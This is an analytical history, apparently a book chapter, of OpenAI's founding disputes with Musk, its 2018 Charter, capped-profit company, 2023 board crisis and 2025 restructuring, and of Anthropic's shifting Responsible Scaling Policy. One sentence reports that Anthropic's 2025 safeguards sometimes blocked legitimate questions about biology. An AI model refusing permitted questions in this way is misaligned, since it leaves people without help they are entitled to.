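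Musk replied to the email nine minutes later. He wrote that he'd had enough and that they should either start something of their own or keep OpenAI going as a nonprofit. He would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. At 3:08 p.m., according to Internal Tech Emails, he added that the earlier terms were "no longer on the table". Altman's full reply the next morning was "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

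Neither Musk nor Altman answered the argument about dictatorship, and Altman didn't answer any of the questions about his motives. Musk had a point about the money, because if Brockman and Sutskever left to start a company, his donations would have paid to assemble its team and he would own none of it.

Two days later Zilis told Musk that both men were willing to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to promise not to leave. Altman had told her that he'd lost a lot of trust in them, that their messages had "felt childish at times", and that he needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Zilis was summarizing, so some of the wording may be hers. She also reported that Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, which was 1% of Sutskever's estimate.

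### Two accounts of the failure

Musk said he needed a majority at first because he was supplying most of the money and wanted OpenAI to go in the right direction, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. He also believed that Altman had supported the plan before turning the other two against it. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk expected his stake to shrink as investors joined, as it had at Tesla, where he once held a majority and now has about 15%. In Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he says the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

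OpenAI says that Musk wanted control for himself and that his co-founders refused because the mission forbade it. The company points to his demand to be chief executive with a majority of the shares and the board, and to the $80 billion he reportedly wanted for Mars. It also says he talked about his children controlling AGI during a discussion of succession. Altman gave similar testimony, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

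Musk is right that he would probably soon have lost his majority of the shares. If the company had sold other investors new shares amounting to 5% of the enlarged total, his 51.20% would have fallen to 48.6%. He is also right that Brockman and Sutskever changed their position late. They had proposed his majority themselves, and they admitted they hadn't been frank. But their main objection can't have surprised him, because Zilis had told him three weeks earlier that it was the one point they would not give up.

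He may also be right about Altman's influence, since Brockman and Sutskever described Altman as the one who had resisted. We can't tell from their description whether Altman acted on principle or because he wanted to be chief executive himself.

OpenAI's account is stronger on control than on ownership, because of the rule about new directors. It overstates OpenAI's part in ending the talks. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI writes "We rejected Elon's terms", but in the email itself Brockman and Sutskever hoped to resolve their concerns and asked whether all four could meet that day. Musk broke off the talks. His terms would have been fairly ordinary for the main backer of a start-up. But all four founders thought this company might end up with more power than any government, and an investor's assurance that his control will be temporary is worth much less when he would have to give up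 that much power.

### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

For the next few months OpenAI stayed a nonprofit and looked for other sources of money. Brockman's journal from November shows that he and Sutskever still preferred a for-profit company. In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering (ICO), the sale of a new cryptocurrency. OpenAI says Musk initially supported the idea. By 31 January he had decided that the ICO would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone connected with it.

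That afternoon Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, warning that it was an imperfect measure. Google was far ahead with 83. Within 45 minutes Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted much larger donations and a more credible board, and he threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Counting papers was a poor way to judge OpenAI because, as Brockman pointed out in his reply, it didn't encourage its staff to write them.

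Brockman's reply that night is the founders' fullest private statement about safety from these two years. Under the heading "Moral high ground" he wrote that this was "our biggest tool", and that to keep it OpenAI must do four things:

- try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity
- put more and more effort into "the safety/control problem", and not the "fig leaf" that Musk had noted elsewhere
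- give governments policy advice they could trust
- "be perceived as" a place that served other researchers and kept its rivals honest

On safety, he added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a reference to the Cold War slogan that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. He wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

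By calling the moral high ground a "tool", Brockman was presenting good conduct as something that would help OpenAI compete, and the last item on his list was about how OpenAI looked. Musk had used the phrase before him, saying on a call the previous September that in changing its form OpenAI must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Musk, a donor, had since demanded a firm commitment to the nonprofit, so Brockman had good reason to put the nonprofit first on the list he sent him. Brockman's journal suggests that it wasn't his own first choice.

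The sentence about everyone dying is harder to explain away. It would be true whatever anyone thought of OpenAI. It also conflicts with the usual argument for founding the laboratory, which was that a victory for Google would be terrible. If losing a race is better than dying in one, then at some point it is right to let Hassabis win. Musk would have especially disliked reading that, so Brockman probably believed it.

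However, Brockman didn't plan as though it were urgent. In the same email, he proposed to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build custom chips and a massive data centre. He also wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, but he gave no result to support this. The previous July, Sutskever had similarly promised Musk that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples" by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, designed to cause an AI system to make mistakes, and researchers were still working on them years later. If Brockman really expected OpenAI to solve safety by early 2021, before the earliest date Sutskever had forecast for AGI, then building at full speed was consistent with his fear of a race, but the whole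 plan depended on that unsupported expectation.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

An hour after Brockman's reply, Karpathy sent Musk a different plan. He estimated that DeepMind might now cost half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford because it had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". OpenAI could become a company, but he expected that building a product would distract it from research and that investors might push it "in the wrong directions".

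Karpathy preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a fully self-driving car in two or three years, and the extra sales would pay for AI research on Google's scale. Early the next morning, Musk forwarded the proposal to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk thought that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, but not zero.

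In its counterclaims, OpenAI applies the quoted phrase "for-profit pivot" to the Tesla merger, but Karpathy used it for the option he was arguing against. The mistake makes Musk seem more eager to turn OpenAI into a company than this email shows, although joining Tesla would also have put OpenAI's work inside a company.

Karpathy's plan dealt with funding but with none of the problems that had come up in September. He did not discuss safety or who would control an AGI that Tesla paid for. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla because Tesla has a duty to make money for its shareholders. Under Karpathy's plan, the same objection would have applied to the whole laboratory, and Musk would have been in charge of the laboratory. OpenAI says its team didn't want to work at Tesla.

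Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to raise billions of dollars a year however they could, and said that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. OpenAI calls the departure "relatively amicable", and the emails support this. Five weeks later, Zilis reminded Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send a one-line resignation. She and Altman kept him informed about plans for what became the capped-profit company. In April, Zilis told him that the Dota program was improving so sharply that people inside OpenAI worried AGI might come sooner than they had thought.

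On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

Musk's 0% applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI soon made such a change, so its later success doesn't prove him wrong, though OpenAI often quotes the 0% as a failed prediction. If anything, he and his former colleagues agreed that OpenAI needed more money. Nine days before Musk sent the email, Altman had told him about a deal he was working on to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. Until then, OpenAI had been doing some of its computing on Google's machines, even though it was founded so that somebody other than Google would build AGI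 first.

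## Written promises: the 2018 Charter, the capped-profit company and the 2025 restructuring

On 2 April 2018, six weeks after Musk said goodbye to the staff, Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI planned to publish the following week. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". In the Charter, the founders reduced three years of private argument to a page of commitments. OpenAI made further promises in 2019, when it formed a capped-profit company, and in 2025, when it converted that company. The emails are evidence of what the founders thought, while the published promises let anyone compare OpenAI's wording with what it later did.

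### The Charter's commitments

In the Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so, so the Charter did not require it to be first.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Any company that builds AGI will gain some power from it, and the Charter has no test for how much is undue.

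The Charter continues, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a trustee must for a child. Normally the beneficiary can sue if the trustee cheats, but humanity as a whole can't. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, partly fills this gap by representing the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Charter also commits OpenAI to minimising conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

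OpenAI's most unusual commitment in the Charter was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Two months earlier, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race, and this clause turned that position into a written commitment. The founders had skipped the question of how a new competitor could avoid making everyone hurry in 2015, and the clause is the closest they came to answering it.

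OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

### How two of the commitments conflict

These last two commitments are consistent if OpenAI leads until someone trustworthy is about to succeed and then stops competing. There is a good argument that the two depend on each other. A laboratory that had fallen far behind would have little to give up by no longer competing, and little help to offer.

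In practice the two promises conflict. A laboratory that has to stay at the front gives its rivals a reason to speed up, which brings on the race that the other promise is meant to prevent. It also has to decide to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and gives a careful rival 60%. The rival is close and slightly ahead, so OpenAI should stop. But the people making these estimates have spent years trying to win, and if they lower the rival's chance by 11 points, to 49%, it no longer meets the typical trigger of a better-than-even chance.

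OpenAI also decides who counts as value-aligned. Its founders distrusted even DeepMind, whose own founders had worried about AI safety for longer. They were therefore unlikely to give up much by promising to help only a project they trusted.

### What changed between the draft and the published text

The draft in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is almost identical to the final Charter and already includes the promise to stop and assist. OpenAI added a short introduction and replaced "assiduously" with "diligently". The only edit that affects the meaning removed "creative" from the draft's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most "economically-valuable creative work".

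A program that wrote better novels and software than people but couldn't drive a van or nurse a patient might have met the draft's definition but not the published one. A program that took over routine office work might meet only the published definition. The definition determines when the promise to stop applies, and it later affected a contract worth billions of dollars.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

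OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors would give, and on 11 March 2019 it announced a company that could take investments. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that any excess would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap at $1 billion in returns. The nonprofit would get nothing from that investment until returns passed $1 billion. If they reached $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million.

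The cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale few companies have reached. OpenAI expected to succeed on that scale, and wrote that it would then generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. A year earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times for large corporate investors. OpenAI justified the cap of 100 times by the risk the first investors were taking, and expected later caps to be lower.

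OpenAI did negotiate lower caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements about the cap, Altman said in 2021 that it was in "single digits". The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate the cap doubles in about four years, and an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year never reaches it.

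The promises about control were stricter than the cap:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to advance the aims of the Charter.
- Investors and employees signed papers accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.
- Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time.
- When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. This included decisions about payouts.

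Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. In the draft, OpenAI said it had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit company, but "we were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". In the published version, it said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. OpenAI also added a warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes" and an assurance that its commitment to the mission would not change.

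That addition is OpenAI's best defence of all its later changes to its structure, because OpenAI had promised to pursue an aim and reserved the right to change the means. But outsiders can check the means, such as a profit cap or a voting rule, much more easily than they can check whether a company still has the same aim.

In March 2019, OpenAI was also still saying that it would focus "exclusively" on new technology, "not commercial products". Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its preferred partner for selling any of its technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no contradiction, telling Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology and would refuse if doing so went against its mission.

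Under the partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which would keep the most powerful technology from an investor. OpenAI and Microsoft later softened this term. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the terms in place by October 2025, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until AGI was verified or until 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026) wrote on 27 April 2026 that the AGI clause appeared to have been removed that day.

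### November 2023: the board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's control had its hardest test on 17 November 2023, when four of the board's six directors, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The other two directors were Altman himself and Brockman, since three others had left the board that year. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, as OpenAI had said they did, and Microsoft had little warning and no vote.

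Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman their own new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised. Anthropic had the chance to negotiate a deal that might have merged it with OpenAI, but Amodei refused. Altman returned on 22 November, within five days of his dismissal. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

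The 2019 rules had kept most directors free of financial stakes so that they could put the mission first, but no rule covered what would happen if the staff sided with the chief executive. The employees did have stakes, and his dismissal endangered a sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Brockman and Sutskever had assured Musk in 2017 that two departures wouldn't stop such a company. They were probably right, but losing 97% of the staff could have left the directors in control of very little.

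The employees may not have acted for the money. The directors explained themselves badly, and many of the staff could reasonably have thought that four people were wrecking the company for no stated reason. It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the cause. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the board could not do its job whatever the dispute was about, because directors who meet occasionally rely on the chief executive for information.

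In its defence, OpenAI says that its new board hired outside lawyers to investigate, and that in March 2024 the lawyers found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders can't weigh the finding against Toner's account.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) argued that its structure had to change again so that a successful business could support a well-funded nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In May of that year OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta in a letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".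 That may be true, but OpenAI kept its most important promise about control only after the two attorneys general pressed it to.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, removing the profit caps. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary shares that rise in value with the company, with 26% held by the Foundation, about 27% by Microsoft, and 47% by other investors and current and former employees. The Foundation's stake was then valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

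Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old caps entitled investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the business ends up paying out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but gets $208 billion from a 26% stake. If the business pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and now gets $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant is worth. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up its claim to most of the proceeds of an enormous success in exchange for more money from a modest one.

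The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared the deal to a mugging in which the victim bargains the robber down to half. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises his argument that the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well, and that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI answers that the warrant makes up for the smaller stake, and that its directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Delaware hired its own adviser and did not object. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the campaigner Tyler Whitmer, the original proposal would have given the nonprofit only about 10% to 20%.

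Mowshowitz is right that the nonprofit lost value in the exchange. Its loss is greatest if AGI produces more wealth than investors could reasonably claim, which is the situation OpenAI designed the caps for. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could get from the warrant, so outsiders can't tell how much of that loss the warrant would make up.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), defended the restructuring by saying that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives". The nonprofit has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for money or never received any. At the end of 2025, its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About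 $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The conversion was then two months old, so the grants that year are a poor guide to what the nonprofit will spend.

### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta made OpenAI accept conditions before they agreed not to oppose the conversion. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions most fully, and Delaware's list largely matches it.

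- The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint directors of the business, and it can also remove them. The business needs its approval to change the mission or sell itself.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
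- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but may attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The safety rule is an improvement. An ordinary public benefit corporation has to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests, and this rule forbids the directors to do that. But in 2019 the Charter came first in everything the company did, while the new rule covers only "safety and security issues", which the California agreement does not define. The founders had counted concentration of power as a safety problem, and a director could now argue that it isn't one.

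The weak point is that the two boards share most of their members. In October 2025 seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the business. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the Foundation's board. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have taken one of the existing directors off the company's board. It added a new person instead, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

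*OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the deal published on its first anniversary, says this meets the minimum requirements but not their intent. Its complaint that OpenAI has dropped safety from its mission is harder to assess. OpenAI's current mission statement doesn't include the word, but Delaware describes the incorporated nonprofit's mission as including "safe development and distribution", and California's agreement preserved the legal mission as it stood at the conversion.

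The same review lists OpenAI's business with companies in which its leaders have a personal interest. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company that the founders considered merging with in 2017, and OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the agreement with California. Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI, though he reportedly took no shares in OpenAI itself. The Charter promises to minimise conflicts of interest, and selling the shares would have done that, although none of this proves that the contracts were bad for OpenAI, which needs fast chips.

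Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like an attempt to do so, but it failed, and pressure from investors has since increased. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*), and by November investors were reportedly valuing it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Directors who dismissed a popular chief executive today would put far more of other people's money at risk than the four directors did in 2023.

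### Does the Charter still apply?

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, including the promise to stop and assist. Delaware's conditions include using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. California's conditions require the company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company "will use".

Six months after signing, OpenAI published a different set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as those that "guide our work". He doesn't mention the Charter, and Euronews (2026) reported that the promise to step aside was missing. He does expect that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old promise, since it could involve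 several laboratories and doesn't require one of them to be close to building AGI. But it is much weaker, because it doesn't specify when collaboration must begin or commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

Altman says in his defence that nobody can predict AI well enough to fix principles in advance, and that OpenAI has far more influence than it used to. In the same post he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain why this one changed.

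OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests a reason. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If so, a leading laboratory that stopped competing and joined another would make such a concentration more likely. In 2018 the founders wrote the clause because they feared that competition would leave no time for safety. Both fears are reasonable, and OpenAI has moved from one towards the other without saying so. It could clear this up by stating whether the 2018 promise still binds it.

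The table sets OpenAI's main promises beside what happened to them by December 2026.

| Promise | Wording | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to everyone (2018) | Use influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" | OpenAI repeated the aim in 2026 but has not announced AGI | Not yet tested |
| Duty to humanity (2018) | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Since 2025 the mission overrides shareholders' interests only on safety and security | Changed |
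| Few conflicts of interest (2018) | "diligently act to minimize conflicts" | Leaders hold stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI | Not kept |
| Stop and assist (2018) | "stop competing with and start assisting" | Still in the Charter, missing from the 2026 principles | Never tested |
| Technical leadership (2018) | "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" | OpenAI remains one of the leading developers | Kept |
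| Limited returns (2019) | "capped at 100x" for the first investors | Ordinary shares replaced capped returns in 2025 | Changed |
| Excess to the nonprofit (2019) | "Any excess returns go to OpenAI Nonprofit" | The nonprofit received 26% and a warrant | Changed |
| Nonprofit control (2019) | "controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board" | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and gave way in five days; two states secured its legal powers in 2025 | Kept in law, failed in practice in 2023 |
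| Power to halt releases (2025) | "halting the release of models or AI systems" | The committee has the power, and most of the Foundation's directors also run the business | Too early to judge |

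## Public warnings and continued development, 2021 to 2026

Amodei and several former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction in Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Tallinn, who had been talking to AI developers about the dangers of their work for a decade, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

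### Anthropic's reasons for building

OpenAI's founders had justified their laboratory mainly by comparing it with Google. Anthropic's founders relied more on a claim about research, which they set out in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. They expected the computation behind the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, and thought there was more than a 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. They gave four reasons why safety researchers needed to work on the largest models:

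- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

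Legg had made a rougher version of this argument around 2008. It is stronger than the counterfactual argument in one way, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic beating anyone, but it only shows that safety researchers need access to advanced models. Anthropic added in a footnote that access to another company's model through an interface wasn't enough, since some of the work involves studying a model's internals or retraining it. That is a fair reason to build large models, but not to sell them or to build the best ones.

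Anthropic's founders acknowledged that safety research might speed up dangerous technology. They said they generally didn't publish capability work because they did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". They trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous. The explanation of Anthropic's motive comes from Anthropic itself, but the delay probably hurt the company commercially, because it had a working chatbot and gave up the chance to release one first.

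Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, six days after publishing its reasons for building it. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it might raise $5 billion and build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the founders' essay, Matuschak complained that the founders had not discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and staff would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and the pitch to investors suggests that he was right.

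A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes the more serious charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The 2023 essay contains no promise to stay behind the frontier, so the charge depends on what people remember from private conversations.

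In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei explains why he wants to lead. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company push others to copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

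Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies that drawback, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His example about recruits is plausible for practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind. Slowing down is different, because a rival that doesn't also slow down gets further ahead.

### Three public warnings in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, who had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada 13 days earlier, signed the letter.

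Musk did not break the terms of the letter. When xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, the six months were over, and by the company's own tests Grok was weaker than GPT-4. So the pause would not have held him back, but it would have stopped OpenAI, and perhaps Google, while xAI hired staff and bought chips. In July Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it and try to do so well. He may have believed all of this, since he and Altman had accepted the same argument in 2015.

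Altman didn't sign the letter. He said in April that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked for an agency to license AI development above some level of capability, and for safety standards and independent audits. His testimony was much closer to his 2015 blog posts than to anything in OpenAI's launch announcement.

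Altman was less frank about extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted the warning about human survival from Altman's 2015 blog and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that the senators should hear what was. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world", but did not repeat the sentence from his blog.

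Congress did not create the agency. A week after the hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but within two days he said it had no plans to leave. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the law's high-risk category. By May 2025, when he testified to the Senate again, Altman thought requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". He could have honestly changed his mind in those two years, but in 2023 OpenAI was objecting to details of a law Europe was writing while he asked for one Congress was not about to pass.

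On 30 May 2023 three chief executives, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Legg and Sutskever also signed it. OpenAI had left this fear out of its launch announcement.

None of them promised to do anything. Google had announced earlier that month that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic had raised another $450 million a week before the statement. Although these men were willing to speak publicly about extinction, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

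### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Those last words limited the promise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, 20 of them due to the team, and OpenAI's total doubled every year. The team's 20 units would have been 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. Even so, 20 units would have been a large allocation for researchers whose work brought in no money.

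People told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to this amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic.

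OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise to supply the computing, even though Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all worried in private about control of AGI and Sutskever was now in charge of the problem. Anyone inside the company could measure whether the promise was being kept. OpenAI could say in its defence that the four years weren't over and that it could have supplied most of the computing later. That might explain a slow start, but not why the company closed the team that was supposed to use the computing.

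### When Anthropic promised to pause

Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it planned to develop models beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards. In September 2023 it turned this plan into a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards for each step up in dangerous capability, and if they weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models until they were. This improved on OpenAI's Charter because Anthropic could test for the trigger in its own models rather than guess about a rival.

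Later versions weakened the promise:

| Version | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| October 2024 | Much the same, but Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| May 2025 | A narrower security standard, which no longer covered theft by some insiders |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone |

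The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters in May 2025. Anthropic had no proof that the model was dangerous, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. About a week earlier, it had changed the insider rule, which made the standard easier to meet. The safeguards still cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate questions about biology.

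Anthropic released the third version of the policy on 24 February 2026. A month earlier, Amodei had published "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a warning about imminent risks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped on its own while competitors raced ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic now said it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

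Kaplan relied on the counterfactual argument, which is a respectable reason for one company not to stop alone. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it first promised to pause. Such a promise is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation was getting closer.

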